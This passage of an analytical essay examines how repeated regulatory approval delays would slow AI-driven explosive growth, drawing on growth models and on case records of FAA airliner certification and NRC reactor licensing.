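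Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that they can safely ignore investment delays, because their estimates of the other quantities are more uncertain than the effect of the delay. That seems reasonable for delays of a few years and growth of around 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, but it would not be for an economy that could otherwise double every few weeks.

Their figure of roughly 60% is also not an estimate of the effect of regulation, which they discuss separately. They argue that governments would generally need lasting global coordination to block AI-driven growth altogether, and they leave open how the length of regulatory delays depends on a technology's value. The capital in the appendix also never improves. The economy only accumulates more of it, so the model is closer to a rule that requires approval for every copy of a machine than to one that requires approval for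 every new design.

### Chips, robots and factories

Delays can differ in length between parts of a technology. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, describes three loops through which AI could improve AI, each with its own delay.

| Loop | Main cause of the lag | Rough length | Chance that progress accelerates once AI does the work |
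|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | training a new AI system | 3 months | 50% |
| Better chip technology | bringing it into factories and making a stock of new chips | many months | 65% |
| More chip production | building new factories | years | 80% |

The paper gives these chances as very rough estimates, each for one loop working alone. It rates the loop with the longest lag as the most likely to accelerate. This fits the mathematics above, in which the lag determines how long each round takes, while acceleration depends on how much each round adds. In chip production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that.

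Lags also differ within a loop. A chipmaker can often start producing a new chip design without delay, but a better lithography machine has to be built and installed first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill do not think the slowest steps would determine the overall pace. They expect AI to take over the quickest steps first and then find ways to shorten the others, such as new techniques for building factories. They also believe the slowest steps contribute only a small part of total progress. In one of their scenarios, AI software improves so much within months that the lags in the hardware loops are already much shorter when those loops begin.

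This argument is less convincing for approval delays. Better technology can shorten the construction of a factory, but it cannot change a waiting period set by law, and it may do little to shorten a test that has to run for a fixed time. Developers could respond by working on whatever needs no approval. The paper predicts that, regardless of approval, they will start with the improvements that have the shortest lags, so slow approval of hardware might lead to more work on software. The paper's estimates do not address this because they leave out regulation.

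In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doubling of robots would take about a year, assuming today's physical technology and AI that supplies all the thinking. In their appendix, they give a few years instead. For one of their approaches, they imagine humanoid robots that build their own factories from scratch with no human help. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its estimate on how quickly a robot could earn enough to pay for another, and finds that the doubling time could be months.

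Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to rise as manufacturers gain experience. They estimate from how costs have fallen in other industries that robots would double in number one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The growth rate then doubles after three years, again after another 1.5 years, again after another nine months, and so on. These periods add up to six years, so Ord's Zeno condition holds and the number of robots would become infinite by then if nothing else intervened. If each improvement in the robots had to wait five years for approval before anyone could work on the next, the periods could not keep shrinking and the number would stay finite at every date. It could still become enormous, as in the earlier example of robots that copy an approved model.

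Davidson and Hadshar leave such human bottlenecks out of their estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares advanced robots with fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, but notes that fruit flies don't have to deal with property rights, planning approval or other regulation.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) contains the most detailed treatment of construction lags. It uses government tables of what each American industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested everything it produced. According to *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, the first article in the series behind that essay, output could double in about 11 months if factories ran nearly around the clock. Adding a lag of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lengthens this to 13 months.

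*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains the small effect with the delay equation from the previous section. A lag hardly affects the growth rate when it is short compared with the doubling time, but largely determines it when it is at least as long as the doubling time. If the whole economy is treated as a single industry and all new capital is delayed by five years, the equation gives a doubling time of 2.9 years instead of 11 months.

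*Part 1* also counts only about half of the construction time as lag, because builders commit materials gradually. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials are tied up for six months and the last for hardly any time, which averages to three months. Waiting for approval after completion ties up all the materials for the whole wait. A year of waiting for approval therefore slows growth roughly as much as two years of construction.

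Binder's series does not calculate how much repeated certification delay would slow growth. In its scenario for advanced AI, *Part 3* removes all regulatory and administrative time and shortens construction to the fastest pace yet demonstrated. It keeps only delays that no regulator imposes, such as the time concrete takes to harden. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, the introduction to an interview with Binder, says roughly annual doubling would hold even under heavy regulation, but this scenario cannot support that claim because it includes no regulatory time.

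Binder writes that regulation will undoubtedly slow deployment, but that stopping deployment would be very hard because factories would move to the states and countries that allowed them. If he is right, the shortest approval lag anywhere would matter more than the typical lag, at least for machines that can be used where they are built. Competition between countries would help aircraft makers less, because aircraft need approval wherever they fly.

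### Where the models agree and differ

| Model | What has to wait | Kind of delay | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | the next generation of AI | a minimum generation time | exponential if gains stay the same, faster if they grow |
| Li and colleagues | research by new AI systems | fixed | faster than exponential if the returns ratio is above one |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | new capital | varies around an average | exponential, at about 60% of the original rate in their example |
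| Binder | new buildings and equipment | fixed for each kind of capital | exponential |

In all four models, growth stays finite at every date. Ord shows, as do Li and colleagues, that the delay is the reason in their models, since similar models without one can reach infinity. In the other two, technology does not improve, so growth would be exponential, and therefore finite, even without a delay.

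The models differ most in whether the gain in each round stays constant or increases. Binder's economy grows by the same factor in every period of a given length, as does Ord's AI in the case he finds plausible. In Li and colleagues' example, the factor keeps rising because the returns ratio is above one. Such a ratio may be realistic for computer chips, since Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill report that each doubling of research effort on computing hardware has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of only 0.32 for the productivity of the whole American economy.

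When the returns ratio is below one, progress in the equation of Li and colleagues slows even without a delay, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the machines' ability to find them. A fixed delay then matters less over time, and the ratio between performance with and without it approaches one. The delay also matters less in the formula for separate generations as each generation takes longer to develop. If the design and build time rises from five years to fifty, a five-year approval lag falls from half of the generation time to an eleventh.

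## Aircraft certification records and development times

The length of the delay is an input to the models above. For airliners, one can estimate it from the programme launch and first flight dates that manufacturers announce and the approval dates that regulators publish.

### From application to certificate

The FAA approves a new aircraft with two documents. A *type certificate* approves the design, and a *production certificate* allows the manufacturer to build it in quantity. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, which relate to the design work roughly as follows.

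| Phase | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The manufacturer briefs the FAA and applies for both certificates | alongside early design |
| Airplane definition | The FAA sets the *certification basis*, the rules that this design must meet | alongside design |
| Detail definition | Both sides agree on the tests, analyses and inspections that will show compliance | alongside design |
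| Build | The FAA audits the factory and its quality system | alongside construction of the first aircraft |
| Test | The FAA inspects prototypes, authorises official flight tests and checks the results | mostly after the main design work |
| Certification | The FAA confirms that the design meets every requirement and issues the type certificate | after testing |
| Production | The FAA completes its review of the factory and issues the production certificate | after design approval |

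The first four phases take a lot of work but add little time, unless a dispute over the rules forces a redesign. The approval lag starts with a finished design, so almost all of it falls in the last three phases.

Each finished airplane also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA describes as the last stage of production. A similar approval for every copy severely slowed the self-copying robots, but airliners aren't used to build more airliners, so a delay at this stage only postpones deliveries.

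### Conflicting records of development time

AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, measured the time from first order to first airline service for jets from the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 to the Airbus A350 and Bombardier CSeries. Its trend line rises from under four years in the 1950s to 1980s to an average of more than six in the 2000s. Where AirInsight could not find the date of entry into service, it added 15 days to the date of first delivery, and for some Airbus models it used the launch announcement in place of the first order. Errors of a few weeks are small compared with a rise of more than two years. A larger weakness is that a manufacturer can take its first order early or late in the design work.

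Leeham News, an aviation news and analysis site, counted from programme launch instead. In February 2026 it reported that development times for large airliners had doubled.

An aircraft's measured development time can vary by more than a year depending on the starting point. Fehrm, Tam and Telesca (2021), in the column *Bjorn's Corner*, report that the Boeing 787's development took nine years instead of the planned five and cost four times as much as expected. Measured from the first order in April 2004 to the first delivery in September 2011, it took about seven and a half years.

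The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, gives a very different account in *Policy, Administration, and Regulation* (2001), a chapter of a report on the American aerospace industry. It says commercial manufacturers had cut their development cycle from 8–10 years to five years by 2000. The Council took this figure from a single source and used it to argue that the Pentagon could halve its own cycle, which averaged 11 years.

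*Development Cycle Time Simulation for Civil Aircraft*, a study for NASA from the same year, suggests a way to reconcile the two. Spitz, Golaszewski and colleagues (2001) interviewed two aircraft design groups and simulated a typical programme. According to the interviews, all-new designs took six to eight years from early market studies to first delivery, and derivatives took 28 to 40 months. An equal mix of the two would average just under five years. If derivatives had become more common by 2000, the average could have fallen to five years even if new designs took as long as ever. The Council acknowledges such an effect for spacecraft, where many of the quicker projects modified existing designs, but does not discuss it for aircraft.

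The earlier figure of eight to ten years probably includes preliminary studies, which AirInsight's measure leaves out. The Council wrote before the 787, A380 and A350 ran late. For all-new airliners, the evidence that development has slowed is stronger than the evidence that it has sped up.

### How much of the time certification takes

None of these figures separates certification from the rest of the work, but Spitz and colleagues provide enough detail for a rough estimate. Their rule of thumb is that an all-new airliner needs 1,800 to 2,000 hours of test flying, and one test aircraft can fly 30 to 50 hours a month. That amounts to about 40 aircraft-months, or roughly a year with three or four aircraft. A derivative typically spends about ten months in flight tests.

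Flight testing thus takes between an eighth and a sixth of the development time of a new design, and between a quarter and slightly over a third for a derivative. These shares include flights that the manufacturer would make even without a regulator, to measure performance and explore the aircraft's limits. They exclude certification work on the ground and redesigns that regulators demand. For example, European rules on escape hatches added several months to some versions of the 737.

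A year of flight testing is short compared with the five-year lag in the earlier examples. But if AI made the other six years of a seven-year programme ten times as fast, development would still take 1.6 years, and flight testing would take more than half of that. For a derivative that takes 34 months, the same speedup would cut development to about a year, nearly all of it flight testing.

Faster design has so far not shortened the development cycle even by that much. Airbus wrote software that designed the fittings joining the wing skin to the ribs of the A340-600 in less than a day, a job that would have taken one engineer about a year by conventional methods. Boeing designed the 777 entirely on computers and tested its systems in laboratories for thousands of hours before the first flight. Spitz and colleagues found that the 777's new methods cut costs and improved quality but apparently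 saved no time, largely because the aircraft was more complex. NASA wanted to halve the development cycle by 2022, but they concluded that its research programmes could not achieve that.

Boeing asked to fly the 777 far from airports without first collecting service experience. The request added some 2,000 hours to the flight tests, about as many as an ordinary new airliner needs in total.

### Reviewing only the changes

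Before the early 1940s, an American manufacturer needed a new type certificate even to offer an aircraft with a different engine. The FAA explains in the Federal Register (2000) that this was not very burdensome, because safety standards changed slowly and the new version had to meet nearly the same ones as the old. When technology and standards began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor required a new certificate only for very extensive changes. Manufacturers could then modify an old design through a series of small changes until it differed greatly from the original, without ever having to meet all the current standards. Some aircraft in production in 2000 descended from models approved 25 years earlier.

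The *Changed Product Rule*, which the FAA issued that year, was meant to correct this while still letting manufacturers reuse approved designs. Under the present version, the treatment of a change depends on its size:

- A change is *significant* if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. The manufacturer must then meet the latest standards in the areas that the change affects, except where this would be impractical or would not materially improve safety.
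- A change is *substantial* if it is so extensive that the FAA must check compliance almost from the beginning. The aircraft then needs a new type certificate.
- For smaller changes, the manufacturer can generally keep to the older standards.

In the first and last cases, the FAA amends the existing certificate, and the manufacturer does not have to prove again anything that the change does not affect. This is one reason derivatives take less than half as long as new designs. Derivatives can also reuse factories, tools and ground tests, and the regulator accepts computer simulation for some of them where it would require flight tests of a new aircraft. Spitz and colleagues put the development cost of a minor derivative at 10 to 25% of that of a new design, though a major one can cost 75%.

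The rule changes how large each improvement should be. With a fixed lag, as the earlier arithmetic showed, a firm should make large improvements so that it waits less often. If larger changes take longer to review, much of that advantage disappears, and a series of small changes may bring faster progress. Eventually the old design limits what small changes can achieve, but by then an all-new aircraft looks slow and expensive to develop compared with another derivative.

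The FAA may narrow that difference. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommended that the agency decide whether a new certificate is necessary by comparing the finished product with a defined reference design. The rule's current wording refers only to the proposed change. Under the recommendation, a long series of small changes could require a new certificate sooner, depending on which earlier design served as the reference.

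### The 737 MAX and the 777-9

Approval times for Boeing's recent derivative aircraft have differed greatly from these typical times. The interval between first flight and FAA approval is the best public measure of the approval lag, although it includes time Boeing spent fixing faults.

| Aircraft | First flight | FAA approval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777-200 (new design) | June 1994 | April 1995 | 10 months |
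| 787-8 (new design) | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 months |
| 737-8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months |
| 737-9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 months |
| 737-7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8.4 years |
| 737-10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5.3 years |
| 777-9 | January 2020 | none by early December 2026 | more than 6.8 years |

The 737-7 and 737-9 are the short and long versions of the 737-8, and Boeing sought approval for both by amending the same certificate. Approval took ten months for the 737-9 and more than eight years for the 737-7. Because both were amendments to the same certificate, the Changed Product Rule cannot explain the difference. Between the two approvals, two 737-8s crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress passed a stricter certification law in 2020, and FAA staff did or directly checked more of the safety work.

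The FAA (2026) announced the approval after "almost a decade of extensive review" and listed the improvements it had required, including new flight-control software, a better pilot warning system and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. Boeing itself had discovered that the old anti-ice system could overheat in rare conditions, according to its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The decade includes the time spent redesigning that system, so it overstates the length of the review. Mexico Business News' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight* (2026) also quotes a Boeing executive who mentions the pandemic and the move to new certification processes.

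Flight testing accounts for little of the wait. The 737-7 made 441 test flights totaling 686 hours. By the rule of thumb above, a single aircraft could have flown them in 14 to 23 months, less than a quarter of the interval. The rest went to redesign, analysis, review and waiting, but the published records don't show how much time each took.

The 737-10 flew three times as many test hours, and the FAA approved it on 20 October 2026, 11 weeks after the 737-7. The Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the approval came nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled the aircraft. The two models' waits for certification overlapped almost completely, and Boeing used some of the same work for both. For example, Boeing used the 737-10 to test a new system for measuring the angle of the airflow, which it will fit to the whole family. But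 the overlap did not prevent the crashes and the new law from delaying every model that was still waiting.

EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) was still a fair account of the 737-10's status in early December. The aircraft had its amended type certificate and production approval, and Boeing expected deliveries in the coming months but had given no date for the first.

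Boeing launched the 777-9 in 2013 as an enlarged 777 with new wings and engines, and planned to deliver the first in 2020, but the aircraft is still awaiting certification. In July 2026, Boeing reported that the test fleet had flown more than 4,800 hours, over twice the usual total for an all-new design, but had completed only half of the planned certification tests. Spread over four test aircraft and six and a half years, that is about 15 hours per aircraft each month, at most half the usual minimum. The required hours cannot explain such a slow pace. The aircraft must have spent long periods on the ground, whether for repairs or while Boeing waited for the FAA, which grants permission in stages, to approve the next set of official tests.

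In September, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, warned that some 777X tests might slip into 2027, according to aero.de's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* attributes the new delay to the aircraft's GE9X engines, which were still awaiting approval. As in the case described earlier, dependence on an approved component delayed the end of the project rather than the beginning. Boeing still hopes to deliver up to 15 of the aircraft in 2027, according to *Boeing stellt Airlines 2027 bis zu 15 777-9 in Aussicht* (2026). Lufthansa should receive its first in the second quarter of that year, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*.

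For the 787, by contrast, 68 of the 88 months from first order to approval passed before the first flight, while Boeing struggled with suppliers and assembly. The aircraft would have been late even if regulators had approved it the day it first flew.

It is hard to know whether the long certification waits of the 737-7 and the 777-9 will recur. Mike Sinnett, who leads Boeing's product development, says that the company has adopted stricter methods of checking how systems are developed and how pilots respond to them, and that schedules will be clearer in future. If he is right, part of the delay came from changing to a new process, and later aircraft will not repeat that part. The stricter checks will remain, though, and another accident could lengthen them further.

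### Air taxis and the cost of new rules

Electric air taxis are a clearer example of a one-time delay. Many are *powered-lift* aircraft, which take off vertically like a helicopter and then fly on wings. The FAA had no complete set of safety standards for them. Its regulations allow it to approve such an aircraft as a "special class", using suitable parts of existing standards and adding new ones where necessary.

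Joby Aviation applied for a type certificate in 2018, and the FAA published the final standards for its aircraft in March 2024. Archer Aviation applied in 2022 and had its standards by May 2024. Joby waited longer partly because the FAA first planned to use its rules for small airplanes, then changed its mind in 2022. Archer also benefited from work the agency had already begun. In 2025 the FAA published general guidance for small powered-lift aircraft, so later applicants should not have to wait while it writes most of the standards.

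They will still have to agree on test plans, build prototypes and fly them. Writing the rules is like the single five-year wait in the doubling example, while testing recurs with every new design. A novel feature can also bring back some of the rule-writing delay. If the general standards do not cover it, the FAA must write special conditions before it can approve the aircraft.

### Why all-new airliners are rare

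Fuel consumption is a useful measure of progress between generations of airliners. Boeing advertised the 787 as burning about 20% less fuel than the 767, which it was designed to replace. That means 1.25 times the distance per unit of fuel. The 767 entered service in 1982 and the 787 in 2011, so with g = 1.25 and T = 29 years, the growth formula gives a rate of 0.77% a year. At that rate, fuel efficiency would double in about 90 years. The rate is almost the same for the 737 MAX, a derivative with an advertised fuel saving of about 14% that came some 19 years after the previous generation of 737s.

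Certification accounts for very little of this slowness. If the FAA had approved the 787 on the day of its first flight, 20 months earlier than it did, the rate would have been 0.82% instead of 0.77%. The gap was long mainly because Boeing did not launch the 787 until almost 22 years after the 767 entered service. If it had begun a successor at once, taken seven and a half years and achieved the same gain, efficiency would have improved by 3% a year. In practice the gain would have been smaller, because the engineers would have had worse engines and materials.

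Manufacturers give several reasons for waiting. McKinsey's *Does a next-generation airliner make business sense?* reports that more than 135 aviation supply chain companies were surveyed about the next small airliner, and that their main concern was its development cost of up to $25 billion, which would take ten to twelve years to recover. Technical feasibility was a close second. Airbus intends to launch a successor to the A320neo by the end of the decade and have it in service in the second half of the 2030s, about half a century after the first A320.

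The timing of an all-new aircraft depends largely on engines. In FLYING's *Boeing CEO*, Dave Calhoun, then head of the company, judged that the available engine improvements were too small to justify one. Aviation Week's *Boeing’s Digital-Design New Airliner Plan Faces Long Road Ahead* describes a launch that depends as much on a cheaper way of building the aircraft as on its design. Customers are not forcing Boeing to develop a new design either, since they have ordered 1,555 of the 737-10, whose basic design dates from the 1960s.

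Development can become much slower even without civil certification. Military programmes do not need a civil type certificate, but BCG's *A Need for Speed in Aerospace and Defense* finds that the typical American programme for a military aircraft or ship grew from about five years during the Cold War to 20. The armed forces have their own approvals and more complicated requirements, so the comparison can't show how long civil aircraft would take to develop without the FAA.

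Certification still indirectly affects the decision to launch a new design. It raises the design's cost, and each year of delay postpones the income that must repay that cost. Spitz and colleagues estimate that flight testing makes up about 10% of the cost. Certification also makes a derivative more attractive by comparison. These effects could plausibly add some years to the gap between generations, but no source here measures them.

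Each generation of airliner depends on the last mainly for knowledge and money, because building the next one does not require the last one to be approved. That knowledge can be available before approval. Boeing, for example, worked on the 777-9, 737-7 and 737-10 at the same time, while all three were unapproved.

Manufacturers can overlap the engineering of successive aircraft more easily than the financing. Developing the 747 in the late 1960s cost Boeing $1.2 billion, more than three times the value of the shareholders' stake in the company. A manufacturer taking such a risk usually needs income from one aircraft before it can afford another, and airlines pay most of the price on delivery. The seven-year delay of the 777-9 has therefore held back money that Boeing could have spent on an all-new design. In this way, an approval delay can recur in each generation of airliners even though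 engineers don't have to wait for one aircraft's approval before working on the next.

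## Reactor licensing records

Reactors have two approval lags, one for each new design and one for each plant. A nuclear plant needs permission for its site as well as its design, and in the United States the owner must get it before construction. By contrast, once the FAA has certified an airliner, Boeing can build hundreds of copies without seeking approval for where each will fly.

### Approvals for designs and for sites

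The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, issues the following approvals. No plant needs all of them.

| Approval | What it covers | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design approval | a design | Applicants can cite the NRC staff's finding that the design meets the requirements |
| Design certification | a design | Applicants can cite a regulation that settles most questions about the design |
| Early site permit | a site | A developer can settle most questions about the site in advance |
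| Construction permit | one plant | The owner may build but not operate |
| Operating licence | one plant | The owner may operate |
| Combined licence | one plant | The owner may build, and may operate once the NRC finds that the finished plant meets set criteria |

A standard design approval does not guarantee that the Commission will license a plant, as American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves NuScale uprated SMR design* (2025) explains. Certification settles more but takes longer, because the Commission must invite public comment and then issue the certification as a regulation. Even with a certified design, the owner of each plant must complete site-specific licensing before building, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator completes first SMR design certification rulemaking*. The owner can obtain either a construction permit and later an operating licence, or a combined licence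 at the start.

Suppose a developer wants to build ten identical plants at ten sites. If the design is certified, regulators review it once instead of ten times, but the developer still needs ten site approvals. These approvals don't have to slow the fleet's growth if owners apply for later sites before the earlier plants open. But if each owner waits until the previous plant is running before applying, a two-year review and five years of construction put seven years between plants instead of five.

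Site approvals also slow improvement when designers need operating data, because a certified design produces none until somebody has licensed a site, built a plant and run it. When copies of a design are built slowly, experience accumulates slowly. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* notes that ten reactors came online worldwide in 2016, while Boeing delivered 748 jets.

Later plants built to the same design can require less work. The NRC's *AP600 Design Certification* (1999) required certain start-up tests only for the first plant or the first three. Owners of later plants could skip them by showing that the earlier results applied. A manufacturing licence would go further by approving both a final design and the factory process for making many reactors. The NRC had never issued one by July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

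### Successive designs from the same developer

Three developers have each taken two related reactors through NRC review. In the table, "approval" means the staff's design approval for Westinghouse and NuScale, and the construction permit for Kairos.

| Reactor | Application | Approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse AP600 | June 1992 | September 1998 | 74 months |
| Westinghouse AP1000 | March 2002 | September 2004 | 30 months |
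| NuScale, 50 megawatts | December 2016 | September 2020 | 44 months |
| NuScale, 77 megawatts | December 2022 | May 2025 | 29 months |
| Kairos Hermes | September 2021 | December 2023 | 26 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 months |

The second approval was quicker each time, by about 60% for Westinghouse, a third for NuScale and nearly 40% for Kairos.

The NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification* (2006), like Westinghouse, attributes the shorter schedule to the design's similarities with the AP600. Members of the public suspected that the agency had cut corners. One objected that it had not required a prototype of a large safety valve, and blamed the schedule. The agency denied this and cited a calculation showing that if the valves failed ten times as often as expected, the estimated frequency of core damage would only triple, to about six in ten million per year. Such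 calculations can save years of physical testing when the regulator trusts the model behind them.

The legal step after the technical review did not get faster. The NRC took about 16 months to turn each design approval into a certification, which brought the total to 90 months for the AP600 and 46 months for the AP1000.

Westinghouse applied for certification of the AP1000 more than two years after the AP600 was certified, but its engineers did not need the AP600's certificate to begin work on the AP1000. No AP600 had been built, so there were no operating data to wait for.

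A revised design can take longer to review than the original. Westinghouse applied to amend the AP1000's certification in May 2007, and the NRC issued the amended rule in December 2011. The amendment took 55 months, nine more than the original certification. NRC's *Design Certification Application Review* shows that Westinghouse submitted three more revisions during the review, so the design kept changing while the agency reviewed it.

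NuScale Power, which designs small reactors for installation in groups, raised the output of each reactor from 50 to 77 megawatts. Utility Dive reports that the NRC reviewed the newer design in less than two years, compared with more than three and a half for the older one. These figures leave out the time between submission and formal acceptance, which was about three months for the older design and more than six for the newer one. Including that time reduces the difference between the two reviews from about 19 months to 15.

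NuScale may have saved more time by seeking only a standard design approval for its second design. For the first, it had also sought certification, and the certification rule came in January 2023, 28 months after the staff's approval. NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Application Review* dates the completed application for the second design to 31 December 2022, after the staff had approved the first design but less than three weeks before that design was certified. NuScale had no operating data to wait for, and it was still looking for its first American customer when the second approval came.

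### Kairos and learning from built reactors

Kairos Power offers the closest test of serial dependence, because it plans to build several reactors cooled by molten fluoride salt and learn from each. Hermes is a test reactor that produces 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Hermes 2 has two reactors of the same size that share equipment for generating electricity. World Nuclear News' *Hermes 2 construction permits approved by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* says that Hermes 2 should provide operating data for a larger commercial version.

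Kairos applied for a permit for Hermes 2 five months before it received the permit for Hermes, but reviewers had finished their safety evaluation of Hermes a month before the new application. According to the American Nuclear Society, they used what they had learned from the first review to complete the Hermes 2 review nearly four months ahead of schedule and with about 60% fewer resources than expected.

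According to the milestones in NRC's *Hermes* and NRC's *Hermes 2*, the review from acceptance of the application to the final safety evaluation took more than 18 months for Hermes and about ten for Hermes 2. The agency wrote a full environmental impact statement for Hermes but needed only a shorter environmental assessment for Hermes 2, also in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Commission decided on Hermes eight weeks after the hearing, and issued the Hermes 2 permits the day after the hearing on them.

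The NRC also approved construction of Hermes 2 before Hermes had produced any operating data. Kairos told Power Magazine that it aimed to commission Hermes in mid-2026, about a year and a half after that approval. Kairos can still apply lessons from Hermes during the detailed design and construction of Hermes 2, and each project needs a separate operating licence before it can run.

A repeated delay could matter for the commercial reactor. If Kairos settles that design only after running Hermes 2, the generation time includes the time to permit, build, license and operate Hermes 2. If it starts earlier, it saves time but may have to redesign a much larger plant.

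In all three pairs, the second design closely resembled the first, so the shorter reviews are good evidence about moderate changes, but a developer that switched to a new coolant or fuel would lose much of the advantage. Review times counted from the application date also leave out earlier work. Kairos began discussing Hermes with the NRC in March 2018, three and a half years before it applied, according to BIC Magazine. The agency credited those talks with a shorter review schedule, so part of the reduction in formal review time may be due to work done before the application.

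### Fuel tests and construction

A developer with a new fuel must show how it behaves after long exposure to radiation, which nuclear engineers call *fuel qualification*. Unlike a buyer's qualification of a tool, it produces evidence for a regulator as well as for the developer.

Technicians place samples in a test reactor, where neutrons damage the material and uranium atoms split, as they would in service. After months or years, the technicians remove the samples, let them cool and examine them for cracks and leaks. They also heat some to the temperatures of a severe accident. The examination can take years too, because the samples are too radioactive to handle directly.

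Hermes uses TRISO fuel, tiny uranium-bearing particles coated in layers of carbon and ceramic. The NRC lists these particles as the main barrier against a release of radioactive material, whereas most other plants rely on a large containment building. Much of the safety case therefore depends on evidence about the fuel. The US Department of Energy irradiated the first samples in its modern TRISO programme from December 2006 to November 2009, and finished the last irradiation in 2020.

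Testing more samples does not shorten the exposure time, just as testing more engines does not shorten an endurance test. A test reactor with a higher neutron flux can shorten it, but the test may miss changes that depend on time or temperature.

The delay caused by testing a new fuel seldom recurs in every reactor generation. Kairos's fuel particles are similar to those developed for gas-cooled reactors, so it could build on earlier tests, and Hermes 2 uses the same type of fuel as Hermes. The AP1000 and NuScale reactors use conventional uranium oxide pellets, which have been in service for decades. None of the three pairs therefore shows the delay that a new fuel would cause. If every generation needed a new fuel, and each fuel took three years to irradiate and one to examine, those four years would recur unless the developer could test several fuels at once.

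Construction usually takes longer than certification. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, builders poured the first concrete for its first AP1000 reactor in March 2013, and it entered service in July 2023. Industrial Info Resources' *NRC Gives Final Approval to First SMR Reactor Design* counts at least 15 American projects for "passive" reactors like the AP1000, worth more than $252 billion, that developers cancelled or put on hold. Only the two units at Vogtle survived. Approving the design did not solve the problems of cost and demand.

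### What a review time of zero would save

The AP1000 is the only reactor in the three pairs with a full record from first application to commercial operation in the United States.

| Period | Length | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 to January 2006 | 3.8 years | NRC review and certification of the original design |
| January 2006 to May 2007 | 1.3 years | Westinghouse's preparation of the amendment |
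| May 2007 to February 2012 | 4.7 years | NRC review of the amendment and, from 2008, of Vogtle's combined licence |
| February 2012 to March 2013 | 1.1 years | site work before the first reactor concrete |
| March 2013 to July 2023 | 10.4 years | construction and start-up of the first unit |

Reviews took 8.5 of the 21.3 years, so the sequence would have lasted 12.8 years without them. If every generation followed this sequence and brought the same gain, removing the reviews would raise the rate of improvement by two-thirds. If construction had taken only five years, the sequence would have lasted 15.9 years with the reviews and 7.4 years without them.

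The 8.5-year figure could be too high or too low. Westinghouse was still revising the design during the second review and would have needed some of that time anyway. But the NRC also had to approve some design changes during construction. According to Power Magazine, the NRC now suggests that some of the changes it reviewed at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety. Without those reviews, construction might have been shorter too.

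The construction permit for Hermes took 26 of the roughly 57 months from application to the planned start. Eliminating the review time would have saved nearly half of that period if Kairos had been ready to build on the day it applied.

Review would take up a smaller share of each generation for a large reactor if reviews were limited to 18 months. Suppose a developer needs two years to design a reactor, 18 months to get it approved, five years to build it and two years to operate it before designing the next. Removing the review would cut the generation time from 10.5 years to 9 and raise the rate of improvement by 17%. If AI reduced the design time to almost nothing, a generation would take 8.5 years with the review and 7 without it. If each generation multiplied performance by 1.54, the increase in output between NuScale's two modules, performance would then double every 14 years with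 the review and every 11 without it.

If designers need only knowledge of the last design to develop the next one, removing the review would not shorten the interval between versions. For example, NuScale submitted its two applications six years apart, although the staff review of the first took less than four years.

### Deadlines and new rules since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set time limits on the NRC's reviews. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the staff must finish reviewing certain applications within 18 months of formally accepting them. Any necessary hearings must end within 24 months, and the Commission must decide within 25. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, reduced the limit for a decision on a new reactor to 18 months.

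The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The deadline was 23 November 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that the agency said in March it was on course to meet the deadline. By May, it had finished five of 27 planned rules (NRC, 2026).

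The NRC did not propose the largest reform of reactor licensing until 1 July, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to consider the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. The proposal would let developers begin more of the construction before they have a permit, and would keep early site permits valid indefinitely if their holders updated outdated information. Both changes would mainly speed up the construction of more reactors of an existing design.

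Of the finished rules, a change to contested hearings could save the most time. Hearings used to begin after the staff had completed its technical review, and they often took years. *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they will now begin as soon as practicable after the agency admits an objection, and that most should end within about a year. If a review takes 18 months and a hearing takes 12, starting the hearing six months into the review cuts the total from 30 months to 18 without shortening either. The rule applies only to new hearing opportunities from about the beginning of December, so there are no results yet.

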